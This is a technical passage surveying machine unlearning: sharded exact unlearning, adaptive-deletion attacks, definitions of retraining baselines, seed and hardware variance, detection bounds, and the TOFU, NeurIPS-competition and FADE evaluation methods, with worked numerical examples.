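Neural networks don't have a simple formula for removing one record. Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning affordable by changing how the developer trains the model in the first place. With a million records, the procedure might go as follows:

1. The developer assigns each record at random to one of 20 shards, which gives about 50,000 records per shard.
2. The developer divides each shard into 50 slices and trains a separate model for the shard. Training starts on slice 1, continues on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
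3. The 20 models never exchange information. To classify an input, each model votes and the majority wins.
4. When someone withdraws a record in slice 30 of shard 7, the developer deletes it, restores the checkpoint that model 7 had reached after slice 29, and repeats the training from there.

Neither the other 19 models nor the restored checkpoint was trained on the record, so the result has the same distribution as rerunning the whole procedure without it. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a version that assigns records to shards independently, provided that the requests don't depend on the models. The restored checkpoint is a pre-exposure checkpoint, but it doesn't leave the usual gap in training because the developer repeats everything that came after it.

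If the record is in a shard's last slice, deleting it takes 1/510 of the work of full retraining. By the same formula, deleting a record from a random slice takes about 1/30. Most of that saving comes from sharding, since slicing avoids only about a third of the work within a shard.

The savings shrink as the developer processes more requests together. On average, 8 random requests affect about 7 of the 20 shards, while 39 affect about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices. On a dataset of customer purchases, handling 8 requests was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy was less than 2 percentage points lower. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast.

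Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 19.45 points. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a hard task with 1,000 classes. Starting from a network pretrained on other images reduced the drop to about 2 points.

"Exact" here means equal to retraining by the sharded procedure. A single model retrained on the whole ImageNet retain set would be much more accurate than the sharded models, so comparing them would show a large gap even though the unlearning was exact. The developer accepts a less accurate model from the start so that the baseline takes less computation to reach. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts this approach to removing a whole class of images.

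### Requests that depend on published models

The proof for sharded training assumes that deletion requests don't depend on which models the developer has published. But people may withdraw their data because of something a model revealed about them, and Gupta and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail completely.

Their example uses a dataset with two copies of every record and a simple model that gives the right label for records it trained on and a blank for everything else. The developer splits the data at random into three shards, trains one such model on each, and takes the majority vote. Two times out of three, the copies of a record land in different shards, so two of the three models give the right label and the vote is correct. Otherwise, both copies are in the same shard, only one model gives the right label, and the vote returns a blank.

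With 300 pairs, the vote is right for about 200 of them. Suppose the owners of exactly those 200 pairs notice that the system predicts their labels correctly and withdraw. The developer deletes their records from the shards as required. The 100 remaining pairs all have both copies in one shard, so the system gets every record wrong. Full retraining would split the data again at random and get about two thirds right. The chance that it would get all of them wrong is (1/3)^100, which is practically zero, so no reasonable choice of ε and δ covers the difference.

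In this example, only the system's predictions are public, but Gupta and colleagues also attacked sharded neural networks on three image datasets with each shard's model public. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, so the attackers guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the image's correct label. They deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, this would happen half the time. The measured rates differed from half by more than chance would explain.

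Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to apply differential privacy to the random choices made in training, such as which record went into which shard, instead of to the records. This limits what the published outputs reveal about those choices. If the developer adds enough noise to the votes, any guarantee for requests fixed in advance also holds for requests that respond to the models, with somewhat larger parameters. Each answer uses up part of a privacy allowance, and when it runs out the developer must retrain everything. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants in their theorem are too large to give useful parameters in most realistic settings. In their experiments, adding a moderate amount of noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only modestly, but this is weaker evidence than a proof because a different attack might still succeed.

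Methods that use no randomness, such as the update to the average, don't have this problem. Neither do methods that draw their random numbers only after a request arrives. Gupta and colleagues include the method of Guo and colleagues in this group, but this is doubtful because that method adds its noise during training.

### When the retrained model reveals the deleted record

Full retraining would have defeated the attack on sharded training, so the attack doesn't undermine retraining as a baseline. Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that the baseline itself can fail.

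A database with two records shows how. Ann's record is either 0 or 1, and Bob's is 1. The curator publishes the total, which is the "model". Bob stays if the total is 1 and withdraws if it is 2. Ann then withdraws either way.

| Ann's record | First total | Bob | Data left after Ann withdraws | Retrained total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays | Bob's 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Withdraws | None | 0 |

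The curator recalculates the total from scratch after every request, so the unlearning is exact. But Ann's deleted record determined whether Bob's stayed in the database, so someone who knows how Bob reacts can work out what her record was from the final total alone.

Chourasia and Shah give an example with two possible databases, {−2, −1, 2} and {−2, 1, 2}. If the published total is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first database has a total of −1, so it shrinks to {2}. The second has a total of 1, so it shrinks to {−2}. The final total therefore reveals whether the middle record was −1 or 1, although the curator has deleted it. They also describe a more realistic case, in which a model reveals that a person was in its training data and many members of that person's group then withdraw. The group is then weakly represented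 in the next model, which can reveal that the person belonged to it.

Their formal theorem uses the median of a database, such as the middle salary in a list. The first published median is one person's actual salary. An attacker then has one other record changed to that value at each step. When the person withdraws at step 10, there is at least a 99.2% chance that the median is still their old salary. This example is less persuasive than the others because the attacker has put copies of the deleted value back into the data, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on those copies reveals the value.

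In Bob's case nobody copied anything, so the problem is the baseline itself. Retraining on the current data, like the stepwise inaction baseline for agents, treats everything that has already happened as part of the baseline, including a withdrawal that Ann's record caused.

This usually matters less in larger databases. One record out of two can easily change what other people do, but one out of a million usually won't unless the model exposes that person in a way others notice. The observer also has to know how people tend to react. Chourasia and Shah acknowledge that their example doesn't contradict the definition of Ginart and colleagues, which covers only requests chosen independently of the model. The example does apply to the definitions of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues, which don't assume such independence.

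### Comparing with anything that doesn't depend on the record

Chourasia and Shah's replacement definition doesn't involve retraining. It requires the unlearned model to be close to some random model that doesn't depend on the deleted record. Formally, they consider the original database with the deleted record replaced from the start. For every way people might respond to published models, there must be a procedure that uses only this altered database and produces nearly the same distribution of models as unlearning does.

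They measure closeness by the Rényi divergence, which for a number q greater than 1 is

R_q(P ‖ Q) = 1/(q − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^q]

Here P is the distribution of unlearned models, Q is the distribution chosen as the baseline, and E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. As q approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of q give more weight to models that are much more common under P than under Q. The definition requires the divergence to be at most ε.

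In the example with Ann and Bob, the final total is 1 if Ann's record was 0, and 0 if it was 1. The baseline has to be the same in both cases, so the best choice is a coin toss between 0 and 1. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every value of q, so retraining meets the definition only if ε is at least 0.69. Chourasia and Shah prove that an attacker's advantage is at most √(2ε), where the advantage is how much more often the attacker guesses a certain record when it is the true one than when it isn't. With ε = 0.69 this bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees no protection, but with ε = 0.005 the advantage is at most 0.1.

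If the requests are fixed in advance, retraining still qualifies as a baseline, because Bob's decision doesn't depend on Ann's record and so the remaining data don't either. A method that always returns the same untrained model also satisfies the new definition. That model contains no information about a deleted record, but the method fails definitions based on retraining because its output is too different from a retrained model.

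An untrained model can satisfy Chourasia and Shah's definition, as it can Sekhari and colleagues', so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Chourasia and Shah therefore add a separate limit on the model's error.

A larger drawback is that deletion for one person now requires privacy for everyone. Ann's record leaked in two stages. The first total revealed it to Bob, and the last total revealed whether Bob had stayed. Chourasia and Shah prove that if an attacker can gain an advantage of more than 0.5 at each stage, the overall advantage is more than 0.25. To prevent this, the curator has to make the published models reveal little about anyone, including people who never ask for deletion.

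Differential privacy is enough to extend the guarantee from requests fixed in advance to requests that depend on earlier models. Suppose a method satisfies the definition with ε = 0.005 for requests fixed in advance, and its training and deletion steps are differentially private with a parameter of 0.001. If people can base their requests on up to five earlier models, the method satisfies the definition with ε = 0.005 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.01. The limit on the attacker's advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

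Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models perform noticeably worse than ordinary ones. Chourasia and Shah propose continuing to train on the remaining data while adding noise at each step. This noise both protects the remaining records and gradually erases the deleted ones. For convex losses, the method's error is of the same order as that of the best differentially private training, which is still higher than that of ordinary training.

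Their definition also bars the curator from keeping secret records. Definitions that apply to one published model at a time can miss a leak spread over many. Suppose a curator regularly publishes the number of people who answered "yes" to a question, plus enough random noise to guarantee ε = 1. After someone withdraws, the curator secretly keeps a record of that person's answer and, if it was "yes", adds half a point to every later figure. Each figure alone still meets the guarantee. But if the true count stays the same, the average of 400 figures has a typical error of only 0.07, so an average near 57.5 instead of a whole number reveals that the person answered "yes".

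Chourasia and Shah's construction adds a hidden signal that shrinks with each release, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the noise stays the same size, a signal that fades this quickly would leave some doubt even after infinitely many releases, so the constant half point makes their case better. Their solution is to let the method keep only the current data and the published model. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) had already combined the definition of Ginart and colleagues with history-independent storage, whose contents reveal only the data it holds now.

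Retraining is nevertheless still a standard baseline. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) and Yoon and colleagues both define exact unlearning by the same equality of distributions as Ginart and colleagues. Retraining also has a practical advantage, because researchers can do it, at least for small models, and compare the results. Chourasia and Shah's definition requires only that a suitable baseline exist and doesn't identify one to train. To show that a method fails this definition, a researcher would have to prove that no such baseline exists, for example by finding an attack that recovers the deleted record.

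## Why there is no single retrained model

The formal definitions compare distributions of models, but a researcher testing an unlearning method usually has only a few retrained models, and often just one. Retraining on the same retain set can produce different models, depending on the order of the training stages, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and even the type of computer chip.

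The chip used for training affects the resulting model because computers round numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 are added in two different orders and the totals are rounded to 16 bits. One order gives 23.390625 and the other gives 23.375. Different types of graphics processor split long sums in different ways, and the small discrepancies build up during training. With the same data order, seed and software, three types of processor produced models with different weights. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions.

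Srivastava and colleagues removed these discrepancies by computing at higher precision, rounding after each intermediate step and recording which way they rounded close cases. A second machine that copied those choices reached exactly the same weights, for networks of up to 117 million parameters. This lets an auditor check a training run, but it doesn't identify one correct retrained model. Removing the forget set changes the numbers the machine rounds, so the old record no longer applies.

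### Two models trained in opposite orders

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study whether unlearning can succeed without knowing the order of those stages. They call an unlearned model retrain equivalent if the average squared distance between its predictions and the retrained model's on test inputs is at most ε. They consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights against it, while gradient ascent, the simplest local method, moves them along it to make the model worse on the forget set.

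The theorem concerns linear models, which multiply each feature of an input x by a weight and add up the results, written x·θ. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders. Each stage penalises moving away from the weights the model had before that stage, so the order affects the result. When there are more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and the two models almost certainly end up with different ones.

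Suppose the forget set is a single example with input x and correct answer y. The loss is (x·θ − y)², and one step of gradient ascent with step size η gives

θ′ = θ + 2η(x·θ − y)x

Writing this equation for both models and subtracting one from the other cancels y. The difference between their weights, Δ, becomes

Δ′ = Δ + 2η(x·Δ)x

Each step multiplies the part of Δ that points along x by 1 + 2η|x|² and leaves the rest unchanged. If x has length 1 and η is 0.05, the factor is 1.1. An initial gap of 0.2 along x grows to 0.2 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 23.5, after 50 steps.

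For k forgotten examples, stored as the rows of a matrix X, the same subtraction gives Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗΔ₀ after t steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two models' predictions on a large enough test set eventually grows at least exponentially in t.

The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. In the example, their predictions for x start 0.2 apart. If the retrained model's prediction is halfway between them, each has a squared distance of 0.01 from it, so both pass with ε = 0.01. After one step the gap is 0.22, so whatever the retrained model predicts, at least one model is 0.11 or more away. Its squared distance is at least 0.0121, so it fails. After 50 steps, at least one is more than 11 away.

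This argument assumes that both models take the same number of steps. Suppose the retrained model's error on the forgotten example is 1.0, while the two original models start with errors of 0.3 and 0.1 that grow by 10% a step. The first model reaches 1.0 after about 13 steps and the second after about 24. A developer could match the retrained model on this example by stopping each run at the right step, but would need to know the retrained model's error. The part of the gap that doesn't point along x would also remain.

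Another objection is that exact unlearning is defined for a fixed training procedure, and the order of the stages is part of that procedure. Each model would then have its own retrained counterpart. This weakens the theorem for short runs but not for long ones, because the two retrained models are a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

### Language models trained in four orders

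The second objection does not apply to the experiments with language models. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence. The datasets covering instructions, facts about invented authors and mathematics always came in the same order. The forget set, which trained the model to refuse unsafe requests and was chosen as a realistic training stage, came first, second, third or last. Removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model share one retraining procedure.

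They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two related methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to the starting model, and SimNPO lowers it without using the starting model as a reference. The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings. The table gives the scores after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set.

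| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 7.893 means that unlearning divided the probability of a typical refusal by about 2,700, while a score of 0.178 means a division by only 1.2. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with refusals last, the same procedure made refusals more likely. The 13B and 14B models used a smaller learning rate, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

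Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of recently learned material the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their scores show two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. The order also affected other abilities. For each of the two largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

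These differences don't seem to come from chance or one choice of settings. Versions of the two smaller Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning. In the smaller Qwen model, the differences between orders persisted across four random seeds and several learning rates.

The training order can also determine whether a model forgets a paraphrase. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, using each of the six possible orders. They then made the model unlearn one of the harmful wordings. The other wording also became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders that began with the unlearned wording.

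In these experiments, the same procedure gives very different results where the target is the same. None of them includes a retrained model, so they don't show which order ends up closest to one. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, working without the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on certified procedures with more access to the model or data. Sharded training, for example, avoids the problem.

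### Training seeds and an achievable ceiling

Even with a fixed order of training, a single original model can give a misleading picture of an unlearning method. Researchers often train one model and run the method on it several times with different seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, instead trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method on every one of them with ten further seeds. For I training seeds and J unlearning runs per trained model, the variance of the average score is

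(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

Here σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to the unlearning seed. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. UNSIR is the method that damaged retain-set accuracy in Yong and colleagues' experiments. When it removed a whole class, the mean σ²_train for accuracy on that class was 38.6 and the mean σ²_unlearn was 22.9. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one trained model would therefore leave a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and a thousand runs would still leave 6.2. One run on each of ten trained models would reduce it to 2.5.

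The problem is easiest to miss with deterministic methods, because repeated runs on one trained model give the same result. One such method, SSD, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in its published code and found that accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds. They didn't retune the method afterwards, so a tuned version might vary less. Another method, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten class, showed almost no variation in that accuracy.

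In a small test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, scores also differed widely between five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, they spanned nearly the whole possible range. Fine-tuning each original model took about ten minutes, so training time is a weak reason for using only one original model at this scale.

In the image experiments, accuracy typically varied less between retrained models than between unlearned ones. But retrained models still differ, and this replication noise limits how closely an unlearned model can match any one of them. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate the limit in *AI Engram* by comparing retrained models that used different seeds. To calculate their Tug-of-War score, they take the accuracy gaps between two models on the forget, retain and test sets, subtract each gap from 1 and multiply the results. Gaps of 1, 0 and 0.5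 percentage points give 0.99 × 1 × 0.995, or about 0.985.

Pairs of retrained models scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 0.985 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On CIFAR-100, SalUn scored 0.980, which is 0.020 below a perfect score but only 0.005 below the ceiling set by the retrained pairs. One version of Kwon and colleagues' method scored 0.988, slightly above the ceiling. It is too close to a retrained model for this score to separate them, so the higher score doesn't make it better than retraining. The researchers also gave the original and retrained models matching seeds in that comparison, which may have made those models slightly more similar.

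Seeds can also complicate comparisons of activations. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that classifiers that had unlearned 100 ImageNet classes came close to retrained models in accuracy, but their internal activations stayed more similar to the original model's. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so it may resemble the original for reasons unrelated to the forget set. Comparing it with another original model, trained from a different seed, would help show how much of the similarity comes from those shared weights.

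### When retraining changes almost nothing

The opposite problem arises when leaving out the forget set barely changes the model. An unlearning method that does nothing will then also match the retrained model. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, derive a limit on this change for a class of well-behaved models whose loss has a single minimum. Removing one of n records changes a prediction by at most C/n, where C depends on the model and the loss. If C is 20, the limit is 0.02 for a thousand records and 0.00002 for a million. Polat, Kurban and colleagues therefore recommend including the original model as a control.

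As in the invented quiz, a retrained model can do well on a deleted record because similar records remain. Polat and colleagues call the retrained model's expected loss on the deleted record the "deletion floor". In their simulations, the median floor was 0.326 of the original model's ordinary test error when the deleted record had no close relatives. With one relative left in the retain set, it fell to 0.041.

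Requiring a model to perform worse than a retrained one can conflict with the formal definitions. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, retraining leaves an expected loss of 0.1, and the person making the request wants at least 0.5. With δ = 0, a method can satisfy both the request and the definition only if ε is at least log 5, or about 1.61, which allows some outcomes to be five times as likely as under retraining.

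However, a low floor doesn't prove that deletion had no effect. Polat and colleagues fitted models to data on 44,344 crystal structures under two settings. For more than half the requests they compared, the setting with the lower floor also had the larger change in prediction.

### Deletions that tests miss

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a test misses a real deletion. The researchers trained 502 models on photographs of pets and aircraft. They deleted single images by retraining without them, starting each time from the same network pretrained on other images. They then tried to detect each deletion with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's responses whether an example was in its training data. With false alarms held to a fixed limit, the attack missed many deletions.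 Because the retraining had excluded the images, these misses were failures of the test rather than of unlearning.

Luo and colleagues first tested only the internal activations that affect the classifier's output. For the 37 pet breeds, these span 36 independent directions, because only differences between the breed scores matter. The researchers then widened the measurement in stages to all 512 directions, without changing the models. For 7.8% of the target images, the test detected the deletion only after they added directions beyond the original 36.

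Three dog images show the range of results. For each image, the researchers used 24 models that had kept it to establish the normal range of activations, 25 more to set the alarm threshold and another 50 to count false alarms. The test detected the deletion of the Great Pyrenees image at every width, with no false alarms. It first detected the deletion of the English cocker spaniel image at 256 directions, with false alarms in 4% of the models that had kept the image. It missed the deletion of the American bulldog image at every width.

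Measuring more directions can cause more false alarms, because each direction is another place where a model can look unusual by chance. For the cocker spaniel, the false alarm rate rose to 8% at 512 directions, above the 5% limit. Each dog also had only one model trained without its image, so these cases don't show how reliably the test would detect the same deletion again.

### How many measurements a test needs

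Luo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements needed to recognise every possible single deletion. Suppose a test computes d numbers from the original and retrained models, and gives each of n training examples its own score, a weighted sum of those numbers. The score should be at least a when its own example is missing and between −b and b when any other example is. With ρ = b/a, the bound is

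d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

The bound follows from arranging the scores in an n-by-n table, with a row for each deletion and a column for each example's score. Dividing every column by its diagonal entry leaves 1s on the diagonal and entries of size at most ρ elsewhere. The table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d. For any square table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. Here, that gives n² ≤ d · [n + n(n − 1)ρ²], which rearranges to the bound.

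If each score must be exactly zero for every other deletion, the test needs as many measurements as there are examples. Allowing some response to other deletions sharply reduces that number. For the 3,680 pet photographs, the lower bound is 98 measurements at ρ = 0.1 and 16 at ρ = 0.25. The narrowest test has 36 directions, so it cannot meet the ρ = 0.1 standard for every photograph, but the bound doesn't rule out meeting the ρ = 0.25 standard.

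This formula levels off near 1/ρ² as n grows. A second bound, which applies when ρ is below 1/2 and at least 1/√n, keeps growing in proportion to log n / (ρ² log(1/ρ)). For a fixed ρ, it only triples when n goes from a thousand examples to a billion, so a large dataset need not by itself make deletions undetectable. Both bounds give necessary conditions for scores that are weighted sums, and a test with enough measurements can still fail because it uses the wrong ones.

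Luo and colleagues show such a failure with a synthetic task in the same paper. The training data contain every pairing of 16 colours and 16 shapes once, and each retrained model omits one of the 256 pairs. In each trial, they drew 1,020 outputs from a model. Tests that counted colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify any of the deletions, but counting the pairs in the same outputs identified all 256.

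The researchers also used the better test to check 18 approximate unlearning methods. Most made 80 training updates per request, and the best met the standard for only 16.5% of the pairs. Gradient ascent almost eliminated the requested pair but distorted the rest so badly that the test falsely flagged other pairs every time. Longer training helped, and five of 28 configurations met the standard for all 256 pairs after 800 updates.

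Requests to delete several examples are harder to check, because deleting only some of them can look much like deleting them all. In a version with 16 pairs, Luo and colleagues calculated the best possible weighted-sum score for each request to delete two. Deleting two unrelated pairs could produce up to 14% of the response to deleting the requested two. If one of the deleted pairs was in the request, the figure rose to 43%, so a test that allowed at most 25% would fail for all 120 possible requests.

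## Experiments that compare unlearned models with retrained ones

Retrained models differ from one another, but in most of the following experiments the unlearned models differ from them much more. Measuring this requires at least one retrained model, so researchers either use small networks or put the forget set in a short final stage of training that is practical to repeat.

### The invented authors of TOFU

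In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned two language models on all 4,000 pairs. The models could have learned about these authors only from the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the retained authors alone has therefore never been trained on the forget set, so it can serve as the retrained model without a repeat of the earlier training. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

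The test of forgetting has four steps:

1. For each question q in the forget set, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase ã of the true answer and five wrong answers â in the same form. If the true answer gives an author's genre as historical fiction, a wrong answer might say romance.
2. The evaluator calculates the truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for the wrong answers and for the paraphrase:

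   R = [average over â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here |â| is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't look unlikely just because they are long.
3. The evaluator computes this ratio for every forget question with both the unlearned and the retrained model, which gives two sets of ratios.
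4. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets. Its p-value, called the "forget quality", is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models.

Suppose the original model assigns the paraphrase a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong answers 0.15 on average. The ratio of wrong answers to paraphrase is then 0.25. A model that was never trained on facts about the author might assign 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. If an unlearning method overshoots and leaves the paraphrase at 0.10 and the wrong answers at 0.40, the ratio is 4. The test can detect this too, because it checks for any difference from the retrained model. Maini and colleagues use a ratio because two retrained models with different seeds may assign different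 probabilities to the same answer. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, which easily passes at the usual threshold of 0.05, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the largest set. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question. If the unlearned model has the same ratios as the retrained model, but with those for questions 1 and 2 swapped, the two collections are identical and the forget quality is perfect.

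A separate score, model utility, covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, so one very bad result lowers it sharply. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even after ten passes through it. On the larger sets, some models reached high values, but by then they were unusable and often wrote gibberish. A later method, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), reached 0.99 on the smallest set.

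### Hundreds of retrained models

Exact unlearning requires unlearned models to have the same distribution as retrained ones, but forget quality compares only one model of each kind. The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, estimated the distributions directly. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how they scored the entries from 1,121 teams.

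The original model was a small image classifier that guessed a person's age group from a photograph. The forget set contained every training image of certain people, about 2% of the total. The organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same original model and trained 512 other models without the forget set. For each forgotten image, they recorded one number per model, its rescaled confidence in the correct age group. The evaluator then tried many simple rules, each with one or two cut-offs, for telling the two groups of 512 numbers apart, and kept the most successful rule.

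The rule's error rates give an estimate of ε, the tolerance in the formal definition of approximate unlearning:

ε = max { log[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] }

FPR is the share of unlearned models that the rule misclassifies as retrained, and FNR is the share of retrained models that it misclassifies as unlearned. If they are 20% and 30% and δ is negligible, the two logarithms are 0.98 and 1.25, and ε is the larger, 1.25. If the rule does no better than chance, ε is 0. An image scores the most points when ε is below 0.5, and the points halve with each further 0.5, so this image would score a quarter of the maximum. The organisers averaged the points over all forgotten images, then multiplied the result by the entry's accuracy on the retain set and on new images, each divided by the retrained models' accuracy.

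Several methods with similar gaps in average accuracy on the forget set had very different forgetting scores. The accuracy gap is a much simpler measure, but it can miss differences on individual images. If retrained models are usually right about one person and wrong about another, an unlearned model with the opposite pattern has the same average. The method with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights, and its score fell more than that of any other analysed entry once the scoring also counted accuracy.

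The estimate of ε is only as strong as the rules that produce it, and those rules use a single number per image. The estimate also takes a lot of compute. In their most careful version, Triantafillou and colleagues compared 1,024 fresh models of each kind and repeated this up to 20 times, which takes up to 20,480 retrained models and as many original ones. Versions that needed less compute ranked the methods in nearly the same way, except for the one that needed the least, which the competition had used. It started every run from one original model, so it underestimated an entry that added no random noise. Lanyon and colleagues' results on training seeds point to the same problem.

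Maini and colleagues rejected the competition's approach, which gets a distribution by showing one image to many models, because it would take too much computation with language models. They therefore get the distribution for forget quality by putting many questions to two models.

### A better score from a model that still recites the answers

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a case in which forget quality improved greatly with almost no forgetting. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and applied gradient ascent to the smallest forget set. Forget quality, which they report as the logarithm of the p-value, so that 0 is best, rose from −20.73 for the original model to −5.03 for the unlearned one. Yet the unlearned model still gave the answers it was meant to forget, word for word from training. When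 asked about one author's parents, for example, it replied that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

The choice of reference answer explains the mismatch. The unlearned and retrained models assigned similar probabilities to the paraphrases, but the unlearned model still assigned far higher probabilities to the original wording than the retrained model did. When Cho and colleagues recalculated forget quality using the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell from −5.03 to −31.05. Maini and colleagues had chosen paraphrases to detect knowledge that survives outside the trained wording, but in this case the knowledge survived in the trained wording.

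Cho and colleagues describe these figures as base-10 logarithms, but a test on two sets of 40 ratios cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The figures are more likely natural logarithms, which would make −5.03 a p-value of about 0.007. Either way, the unlearned model still fails the test at the 0.05 threshold, but anyone ranking methods by forget quality would have seen a large improvement.

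### Measuring the distance in both directions

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no chosen answers. They call it FADE, for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. Let p_R be the retrained model's probabilities, p_U the unlearned model's, c a prompt and x a response. Then

FADE = E_{x∼p_R}[log p_R(x | c)/p_U(x | c)] + E_{x∼p_U}[log p_U(x | c)/p_R(x | c)]

The first average is over responses from the retrained model, and it is large when the unlearned model assigns very low probability to responses that the retrained model is likely to produce. The second is over responses from the unlearned model, and it is large when those responses are very unlikely under the retrained model. Each average is a KL divergence, and FADE is the sum of the two. In the hypothetical four-option question at the start, the divergences were 0.32 and 0.37, which gives a FADE of 0.69.

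For language models, Cho and colleagues estimate each average from 100 sampled answers per question. They also calculate FADE between models retrained with different seeds, which gives the best score an unlearning method can be expected to reach. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came close to it. With NPO and with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, FADE levelled off far above that score. With gradient ascent, and with a version that also trains on the retain set, FADE grew as unlearning continued. The fifth method had nearly perfect forget quality on the largest forget set and kept the model useful, but its FADE was also far from that score.

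A large FADE doesn't show what kind of difference produced it. The measure has no upper limit, and a model that assigns high probability to nonsense can score far worse than one that reproduces every answer it was meant to forget. An increase after unlearning is therefore evidence that the model doesn't match a retrained one, but not that it remembers more than before.

### Why refusal and gibberish differ from ignorance

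One TOFU question is about the profession of an author's father. The table shows the negative log-likelihood, under each of five models, of three of the answers that a retrained model often gives. A lower number means a more likely answer.

| Father's profession | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
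| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| Accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

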